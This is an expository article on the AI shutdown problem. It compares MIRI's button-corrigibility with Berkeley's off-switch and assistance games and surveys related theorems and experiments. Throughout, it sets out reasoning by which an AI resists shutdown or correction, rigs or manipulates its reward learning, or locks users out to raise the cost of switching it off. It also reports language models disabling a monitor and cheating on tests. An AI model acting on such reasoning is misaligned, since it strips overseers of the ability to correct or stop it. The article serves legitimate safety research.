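0.5 × U2(m) + 0.5 × U3(m) < 0.5 × U2(h2) + 0.5 × U3(h3)

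Here m is the outcome the AI gets by optimizing the average, and h2 and h3 are what people would bring about if U2 or U3, respectively, were right. People can be much less capable than the AI and still do better, because they would pursue the right function while the AI has to compromise. Their advantage grows with the number of very different functions the AI considers possible, but it can also disappear. If U2 counts paperclips and U3 counts staples, a universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples would probably score higher on average than anything people would do.

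So far, the argument favors the Berkeley approach. But the AI has a sixth option, which is to avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence it can about which function is right, and then optimize that one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best the AI could achieve under the right function is 100. Whatever is ideal under either U2 or U3 is worthless under the other, and the best compromise scores 50 under each. People would achieve 60, and the time spent learning lowers the AI's score by 5.

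| What the AI does | If U2 is right | If U3 is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on with U1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to U2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switches to U3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Optimizes the average | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shuts down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns, then optimizes | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The AI resists shutdown only because it has the option in the last row. Its learning doesn't have to be very reliable. If it picked the right function with probability q, that option would be worth 100q − 5, which is more than 60 whenever q is above 0.65. The AI still treats people as a source of information, but it no longer lets them decide whether it shuts down.

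### Resistance before the learning starts

The AI may resist shutdown even before it has finished learning, because shutting down now would take away its chance to learn later. People therefore can't count on having that time to find their mistakes. In the table, the AI resists while it still has no idea whether U2 or U3 is right, because the 95 already includes the benefit of finding out. It needs to predict only that it will be able to choose better afterwards, not what it will learn.

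Arbital makes a stronger claim about advanced machines. Let T be the function that an AI would maximize once fully updated, meaning that it had learned everything the available evidence could show. If people can predict that T would lead the AI to reject human interference, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too. It will therefore resist or accept correction just as if its programmers had given it T from the start.

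The programmers could try to make the AI believe that it can never find out which function is right. The sixth option would then be no better than optimizing the average. But this also removes the reason to shut down. Shutdown scored 60 because people would do one thing if U2 were right and something else if U3 were, and the AI can learn which is right by watching them. If people would do the same thing in both cases, the AI could bring about that outcome itself, so shutdown can't average more than the 50 the AI gets from its best compromise.

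People might not know which function is right, and might take decades to work it out. In that case, the AI could learn little from them today. But if it could wait and watch without doing harm, it would still expect to do better by staying on.

The problem arises again if people try to replace the AI's learning rule with a better one. As MIRI argued in 2015, the AI judges the replacement by its existing rule. Since that rule leads to T, the AI resists any change that would lead elsewhere.

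Arbital still considers uncertainty necessary, because without it a machine can't represent the possibility that its programmers guessed its utility function wrongly. A corrigible machine would also have to believe that its own reasoning about its goal will reach the wrong answer, even after taking that belief into account. This is hard to arrange because a machine treats people's alarm as evidence, updates on it and then trusts the result. The article compares this difficulty to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. It suggests that some nonstandard decision theories, which can represent that situation, might help with corrigibility.

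### Russell and Yudkowsky on building such machines

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (October 2022) explains the argument and includes replies from Russell and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of MIRI's 2015 paper. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color but doesn't know what the color is. Its programmers argue that it should let them switch it off, since people would then make plenty of things in the right color. The AI asks them what the color is, they answer "red", and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

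Alexander had also written that nobody knows how to give a modern AI this kind of uncertainty. Developers train these systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network towards whatever scores better, and the process has no obvious place for an instruction to infer what people want. Russell replied that this applies at most to deep learning. Future systems might combine it with parts that people program, as the game-playing program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a conventional search tree.

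Yudkowsky accepted that people can train some systems that appear to pursue clear goals in well-defined artificial environments, but he doubted that this would carry over to far more general systems. He also doubted that anyone could aim such a system at things in the world instead of at its sensor data. A programmer can reward a system for what a webcam shows, but doesn't know how to make it pursue the actual paperclips in front of the camera.

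Since then, researchers have trained assistants on much larger assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, sets one of these games in a version of Minecraft. A player has the plan of a house, and an assistant helps to build it without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct block either of them places or removes, and lose one for each mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

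An assistant trained with a standard method was no help. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero with a network that also predicts the plan and the player's next action, and uses these predictions to search for good moves. With a simulated player, the resulting assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the player's own building actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

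Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a shortcut, rewarding the assistant only for its own moves. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the player from acting so that it could make the moves itself.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models without any extra training. The assistant writes down several guesses about what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the inconvenience. On household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users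 could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often acted without asking first.

These results support Russell's view that deep learning can produce assistants that infer a hidden goal, although Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that solving assistance games exactly is still intractable in general. Yudkowsky's doubts remain, because he had already conceded the case of clearly defined goals in artificial worlds, and the plan of a Minecraft house is such a goal. The language assistant relies on a language model to estimate how well an action serves each possible intention, so it can be no more accurate than those estimates. Neither experiment gave the assistant an off switch that it could disable. The language assistant also stops asking questions once another answer is no longer worth the trouble, and Yudkowsky expects a more powerful machine to stop deferring at that same point.

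### Does learning values only move the problem?

Alexander had argued, much as MIRI did in 2015, that assistance games "kicked the can up a meta-level", because programmers still have to get the rule for inferring values right the first time. Russell objected that one could dismiss all of computer science on the same grounds. Someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a program to calculate it and prove the program is correct.

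Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that looking for one is progress towards a machine that nobody would need to switch off. But he didn't think anyone knew such a rule, and he argued that the approach makes no progress on shutdown. If the machine uses the rule and learns the wrong preferences, it will pursue them, and its best plan is still to extract what information it can from people and then act without them.

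Russell's analogy is a good reply to the charge that nothing has been gained. It is less reassuring about safety, because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but people have no comparable test for a complete account of their values. They might notice an error when they saw what the machine did, but by then they would need the machine to accept correction.

### Weak priors and gradual convergence

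Russell's third objection was that the machine would still let people switch it off. It would begin with a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and narrow it as evidence came in. As long as it could learn more, it would choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in the meantime.

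Russell then applied the off-switch game to the sixth option by treating "do nothing, keep observing" as the action the robot proposes. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with a robot that insists on it. But while observing, a robot might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless it is already certain what people will decide, it does better to let them decide.

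In the illustration, staying on to learn beats shutting down under both U2 and U3. The AI is therefore certain that staying on is better, so it can only interpret a button press as a mistake. Suppose it also considers a fourth possibility, in which staying on to learn does serious damage, worth −200, and shutting down is still worth 60. Shutting down is then better if the fourth possibility's probability is above 35/295, or about 12 percent.

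The AI might start well below that figure. But people might reach for the button even when the AI proposes only to keep observing. If they are ten times as likely to do this when observing is harmful as when it is safe, a prior probability of 1.4 percent that observing is harmful is enough to make the AI shut down. In this case, uncertainty about its goal leads the AI to defer because it is also uncertain whether learning is safe.

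Russell thought that MIRI's argument misunderstood the proposal. In his view, an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except, say, people wanting paperclips in one of three colors. He added that a small error might not matter. If the prior excluded people's true utility function but included one close enough that maximizing it gave them at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

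Yudkowsky replied that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up so far from human values that maximizing the result would destroy everything people care about. He added that a perfect rule would still produce a machine that was aligned but wouldn't let people edit it, even to add a line of code the programmers had left out.

Alexander and Russell use "0.1 percent" differently. Alexander had written that MIRI's argument still applies if the AI's utility function is 0.1 percent different from people's, while Russell's 0.1 percent is the most that people lose. A goal that is almost identical to people's can still lead to a terrible outcome if it leaves out one thing they need. Skalse and Abate's results on inferring values from choices show that small modelling errors can have large effects, at least in the worst case.

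### What the disagreement depends on

Alexander concluded that the main question is whether the AI could end up with an "uncorrectably wrong" model of what people want. He thought Russell's replies made sense if it couldn't and Yudkowsky's made sense if it could.

If the learning rule converges on what people really want, the machine stops deferring only when it can serve them better without their corrections. A commenter on the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a machine "aligned but not corrigible" and thinks that would be fine. If the rule converges on something else, uncertainty only delays the machine's resistance to correction, and may not even do that if the machine foresees what it will learn. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that a machine with a faulty prior or reward function won't converge on the truth.

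The rule may not have to converge exactly. Arbital lists cases in which a small difference need not lead to conflict. The best outcome might be the same under both sets of values, the AI might want only to complete a limited task, or it might expect to lose more by fighting people than by giving way. The forum commenter makes a similar point about a household robot, which doesn't need to find the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

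The delay may also be short. The forum post argues that caution comes from the information a machine still expects to gain, not from uncertainty itself, and that this expected gain falls towards zero quite fast. The off-switch game shows a similar effect. Suppose Alice is noisily rational with a β of 10, and Rob's beliefs about a hotel follow a bell curve with an average of 10. If the standard deviation is 30, the incentive to defer is 6.0. If Rob learns enough from other sources to reduce the standard deviation to 10 without changing the average, the incentive falls to −1.3 and Rob books without asking. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the off-switch game to two machines. They likewise expect machines that learn the human's preferences to lose their corrigibility eventually if she isn't perfectly rational.

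A machine with a good learning rule and a machine with a bad one may both ask questions and accept corrections at first, so people can't tell from early deference which they have. People can use that period to examine what the machine has learned, unless it has already concluded that it should hide this from them.

### Steering the lesson

A fully updated machine at least has a reason to learn the truth, as its rule defines it, but other learning rules give a machine a reason to avoid the truth or to choose what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that act on a reward function while still learning it.

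Their main example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", becoming a banker earns a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", becoming a doctor earns only 1, because that goal is harder to achieve. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother. This would be true even if asking her lowered the reward by 1 under either goal, since 9 is still more than 1. The child learns nothing by asking and in effect chooses the goal by deciding which parent to ask.

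The same rule can also lead an agent to avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a robot on a small grid, where every step lowered its reward by 0.1 and both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The robot could predict this answer, but its rule gave each career a weight of one half until it asked. It therefore calculated that going straight for the banker's money was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the nearer parent and then becoming a doctor was worth 0.7. The robot went for the money, which was really worth −0.1.

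Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An agent can still manipulate a process that isn't riggable. For example, suppose a chess program plays white or black depending on a coin toss and gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process isn't riggable, but the program makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

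They therefore propose a stricter standard. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. An ideal assistance game meets this standard as long as Alice's utility function is fixed. Basing the reward function on a hypothetical can also meet it. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put it in the envelope. It gains nothing by tampering if people instead tell it to maximize the reward function they would have put there if they had never switched it on.

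But Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to define a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If they leave the rule open to correction, the machine may gain by influencing the corrections. Fixing it in advance requires them to get it right the first time, which an off switch was supposed to make unnecessary.

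## Whether the two papers address the same problem

MIRI and the Berkeley group both wanted a machine that would not disable its off switch, but researchers disagree about whether they were working on the same problem. Some regard the off-switch game as a better statement of the shutdown problem. Others think it leaves out the case that worried MIRI most, a machine with the wrong values. Koen Holtman thinks that people use the word "corrigible" for two different properties and that a machine should have both.

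### The case for a single problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model an "alternative formulation" in 2017, which implies that they were restating MIRI's problem, not replacing it. Thorstad implies the same by treating the Berkeley approach as a standard solution to the shutdown problem. Thorstad's supporting example is a dog that would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once its owner says "drop it".

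Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request can change those preferences because it is evidence of danger, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes may think blocking the button is worse after a request.

But Thorstad's version of the problem is narrower than MIRI's. It covers only cases where the machine's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, so anyone who asks for shutdown is right. Thorstad also expects the machine to care at least somewhat about what people want, and puts the burden of proof on those who doubt it. A machine can disobey people without being willing to kill them. If the human is right and the machine's values are roughly right, little remains of the problem that Soares and colleagues described.

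Hadfield-Menell's account on AXRP suggests a better argument that the two papers address the same problem. He uses assistance games mainly to analyze how people convey their goals to machines, and he includes AI developers among the players. When people write down goals for future systems, he said, "We are the humans in this assistance game." The real game would have many people, changing goals and much hidden information.

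If so, the Berkeley theory can cover a mistaken goal. Writing the function U_N and pressing a button are both things the programmers do, and a machine could treat both as evidence about what they want. A press would then suggest that they had written the wrong function. This would improve on a machine that takes U_N literally. But somebody still has to write the rule for interpreting U_N, and MIRI asked what happens when that rule is wrong too.

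### A last resort for wrong values

Ryan Carey, who received feedback from Soares on his 2017 paper about assistance games, saw MIRI's shutdown button as a last resort. Carey and Everitt later restated the requirement that a corrigible system help its operators despite errors in its own utility function. A method that needs the human's true utility function would therefore not be a satisfactory solution.

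The Berkeley robot doesn't need to be given that function, but, as Hudson objects, its designers still have to aim the robot at it. Hudson lists three reasons for changing a machine's goal:

- the developers specified the wrong goal, as when training a chatbot to win users' approval makes it flatter them;
- they specified the right goal, but the machine learned a different one;
- they changed their minds about what they wanted.

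The Berkeley approach can handle the human changing their mind if the robot's model allows for it, and a wrong specification if the robot treats the specification as evidence of what the human wants. It offers no solution when training produces a machine that isn't trying to serve the human.

Designers can concentrate on making the machine's uncertainty accurate if they trust their training method; otherwise, they need a shutdown button that works regardless of how training turned out.

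### Two kinds of corrigibility

Holtman calls the off-switch game's approach "orthogonal" to that of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, which builds on MIRI's. A machine that learns from feedback is corrigible in one sense, because later instructions can overrule earlier ones without anyone changing its basic goal. But it has an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that makes a high score easier to get. What it learns may drift far from human values, especially if a correction can make it less willing to accept further corrections.

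Holtman calls this property preference-learner-corrigibility. MIRI studied button-corrigibility, in which people can change or stop the machine by a fixed procedure and the machine is indifferent to whether they use it. Holtman regards the two as independent safety layers and has sketched a machine that combines them. One group of people teaches the machine by giving it feedback. A second group, which never talks to the first, only watches and controls the emergency stop, in case the machine has manipulated the first group.

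The layers can conflict. If Alice reaches for the switch, a machine that learns her preferences has a reason to find out why, but indifference to the switch removes that reason, so the machine may ignore some of the best evidence that it has made a mistake. The layers also conflict when the learner is confident that Alice is wrong to press the switch, and a designer then has to decide which layer takes priority.

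### Four cases

Suppose Rob, the assistant, wants to book a hotel that is really worth either 20 or −20 to Alice, and she presses the off switch. Rob's judgment of the hotel may be right or wrong, and so may Alice's decision to press the switch.

| | Rob judges the hotel correctly | Rob misjudges the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is right to press | Rob thinks it is bad. MIRI and Berkeley: stop | Rob thinks it is good. MIRI: stop. Berkeley: stop if her press changes Rob's mind |
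| Alice presses by mistake | Rob thinks it is good. MIRI: stop. Berkeley: stop if her press changes Rob's mind | Rob thinks it is bad. MIRI and Berkeley: stop |

The two framings can disagree only when exactly one of Rob and Alice is mistaken. Stopping is then worth 0, while going ahead is worth −20 if the mistake is Rob's and 20 if it is Alice's. An ideal machine would stop in the first case and go ahead in the second, but Rob can't tell them apart, because in both Alice has pressed the switch and Rob thinks the hotel is good.

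Let w be the probability that Rob is wrong in such a conflict. Going ahead is worth 20(1 − w) − 20w, so stopping is better if w is above one half. If a bad booking were worth −200 to Alice instead of −20, stopping would be better whenever w is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. In the Berkeley framing, Rob calculates w from its own model. In MIRI's framing, the designers decide in advance that Rob will stop, partly because a machine with a bad model will also get w wrong. For example, Carey's robot with the sign error assigned zero probability to its reward function being faulty.

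The main theorem of the 2017 paper assumes that Alice never presses by mistake, which leaves only the top row of the table. If Rob knows this and its model allows for the hotel being bad, her press always convinces Rob that it should shut down. The two framings then require the same behavior, so the game can look like a solution to MIRI's problem. The requirements differ once Alice can make mistakes or Rob's model rules out the truth.

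In MIRI's model, pressing the button also does more than refuse one booking, because it stops Rob from making later ones. Suppose Rob picks hotels to earn commission and happens to choose one that Alice would love. She should accept that booking but still switch Rob off before it makes the next one.

Alice can also fail to press the off switch when she should. If Rob mistakes a bad hotel for a good one and she lets him book it, neither framing's rule about obeying the switch protects her.

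### Obeying, informing and being safe to switch off

Carey and Everitt's definitions cover this case. Their property of shutdown instructability, which the chatbot example introduced earlier, has three parts:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the machine and any subagents are certain to shut down. In symbols, P(S = 0 given do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request, S = 0 is shutdown, and "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, whatever the machine has done before.
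- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can see, carrying on would be worse for her than shutting down. The machine has to make sure that this holds.
- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average, so E[U if S = 0] is at least 0.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever carrying on looks worse, and an obedient machine complies. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as shutdown on average, and caution means that shutdown is worth at least 0.

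Caution rules out a case in which Alice loses even though Rob is obedient and she is vigilant. Suppose Rob moves her tickets and passwords into an account that only Rob can open, so that she would lose 30 by switching Rob off. She then has no reason to switch Rob off over a booking that loses her 20, so she accepts that loss.

The definition permits some manipulation. For example, a machine might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure and the manipulation together are better for them than shutdown, a vigilant human needn't object. MIRI's broader definition would rule out such manipulation.

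Utility indifference provides obedience but does not ensure vigilance or caution. Carey and Everitt prove that, under four assumptions, it produces a weaker form of instructability that requires obedience only to requests that actually occur. The assumptions are that the agent's preferred plans leave the human vigilant, that those plans leave obedience possible, that both answers from the human always have some chance of occurring, and that shutdown does no harm. Causal indifference gives full obedience under weaker assumptions, but it does not ensure vigilance either.

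Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance-game agent, the kind used in the Berkeley approach, shuts down whenever it should if it knows the human's preferences and everything she has observed, controls its own shutdown, and faces a human who never requests shutdown needlessly. To prove that the agent would also obey her, they assume that it remains uncertain whether shutdown is better. A machine will rarely both know her preferences and have this uncertainty, and they say that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

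They also prove a theorem that shows why one might want a machine to be obedient even if it already makes good decisions. Suppose the human's values change, and her requests change with them, but she remains vigilant. A machine is guaranteed to serve her at least as well as shutting down would, under every such change, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. If Alice stops liking beach hotels overnight, an obedient Rob will stop when she says so, even if it hasn't yet learned why.

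Carey and Everitt's own method is to maximize any reward subject to the three conditions. This works by definition, but vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could build a machine to maximize it instead. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, using tools that detect lying, and favoring actions with small or reversible effects. It is an open question whether these come close enough, since the theorem requires vigilance with certainty.

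### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi uses Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game but doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences to make the robot defer. Instead, deference has its own score, which outweighs the others. Suppose a hotel's value to Alice is between -100 and 100, and the weights are 1 for the task and 1,000 for deference. Acting without asking lowers the weighted deference score by 2,000 and can raise the task score by at most 200. With suitable weights on honesty and low impact, the robot always asks.

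Nayebi's first theorem proves this for a single round, whatever the robot and the human each know and however often she makes mistakes. In the table of four cases, this Rob always stops. But it also stops when Alice is plainly wrong. Suppose Rob is certain that a hotel is worth 50 to her, and she rejects half of all good hotels by accident. Asking her is then worth 25 on average, and booking without asking is worth 50. Rob still asks, whatever evidence it has about her mistakes.

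Nayebi also proves that obedience and benefit are independent. A robot can ask permission for harmful actions that the human keeps approving, or benefit her without asking. To guarantee that she benefits, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution, two conditions from Carey and Everitt. The honesty score doesn't ensure vigilance, because it penalizes false statements but not silence, so a robot that says nothing gets the full score. The task score may give the robot a reason to say more, but it is the score most likely to be wrong.

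A second theorem allows for errors in the scores and in the robot's planning. The chance of a failure, such as acting without permission or lying, is at most a constant times the total error. If each of the three safety margins is 100 points, the constant is 0.03, so a total error of 1 point gives at most a 3 percent chance of failure. But the bound uses the largest scoring error in any possible situation, not the average. One situation in which the robot badly misjudges what counts as deference makes the bound useless, and raising the weight on deference magnifies that error along with the score.

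The extension to many rounds works only for a machine that places almost no value on anything beyond the current round. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Wγ / (1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is how much the machine values each round relative to the one before, and W is the largest possible sum of the weighted scores. The smallest margin is less than the weight on low impact, and W is more than 4.5 times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one tenth. With γ that small, the bound on failures grows more than tenfold with each additional round. Successors obey because Nayebi defines creating a successor as passing on the same scores, which assumes the fourth desideratum instead of deriving it.

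Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever become incorrigible. People can efficiently check a limited number of steps, so they would have to keep checking.

### Keeping the goal and accepting corrections

Hudson's corrigibility transformation is closer to MIRI's original project because it starts from a goal that may be wrong. In Hudson's grid example, suppose the target is worth 10, the tile has a 50 percent chance of triggering a shutdown request, and the detour to disable requests reduces the value to 9. The transformed goal scores each action as if the robot refused all requests, then adds a small bonus of 0.1 for accepting them.

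| What the robot does | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there, refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight there, accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disables requests first, refuses any others | 9 | 9 |
| Disables requests first, accepts any others | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. It receives its reward when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, so it gains no further reward by staying on. The reward is still a prediction of long-term value, so the robot can plan ahead.

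Hudson proves that until the first request arrives, a robot with the new goal does as well by the old goal's standard as a robot with the old goal. The proof assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the robot has. Another theorem is that if the robot has a rich enough set of actions, any goal that lets people interrupt an action halfway through must reward the choice itself and not what follows from it. This supports MIRI's suspicion that corrigibility fits badly with ordinary goals about outcomes.

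The method needs accurate predictions of what would happen if the robot refused, and it gives the robot the power to refuse. To cover successors, Hudson assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents and penalizes those actions heavily, the kind of fix MIRI had rejected. Hudson relies on the original goal to make the robot vigilant and cautious. If that goal is wrong, the robot may accept every correction but not help people notice when one is needed.

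Hudson tested the transformed goal on three language models. He gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they meant to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still cheated in about nine cases out of ten, so the transformed goal made them easier to stop but did not make them behave better.

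Thornley's proposal removes the incentive to resist shutdown in another way, by training agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. If an agent could collect 1 coin before shutdown, or 100 by delaying it, an agent trained to be neutral would choose at random and collect 50.5 on average. That is a serious loss if the delay is harmless, though the design is meant to avoid such delays.

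Max Harms, who developed the theory "Corrigibility as a Singular Target", told Wiblin in October 2025 that most approaches treat corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, and that the other goal gives the machine reasons to undermine the constraint. Harms would make corrigibility the only goal. This would remove the conflict between corrigibility and other goals, which Nayebi manages with weights and Hudson with a counterfactual. Harms said that essentially no empirical work had tested the idea.

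### What tests on language models can show

Shutdown tests on language models measure whether the models comply but not why, and the two framings differ mainly on the reason for complying. In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad describes, telling Grok 4 that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task left resistance at 67 percent. Telling it that the instruction took priority over all others reduced resistance to 2 percent. A model could respond this way because it treated the instruction as evidence of what the user wanted, or because it simply ranked its instructions. The Google DeepMind researchers found that three models also stopped resisting when told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in that setting. None of these tests measures how uncertain a model is about people's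 preferences. A more informative test would give a model evidence that a shutdown request was a mistake and vary the strength of that evidence. A model that reasoned like the Berkeley robot would become less willing to comply as the evidence grew stronger, while one that met MIRI's standard would shut down every time.
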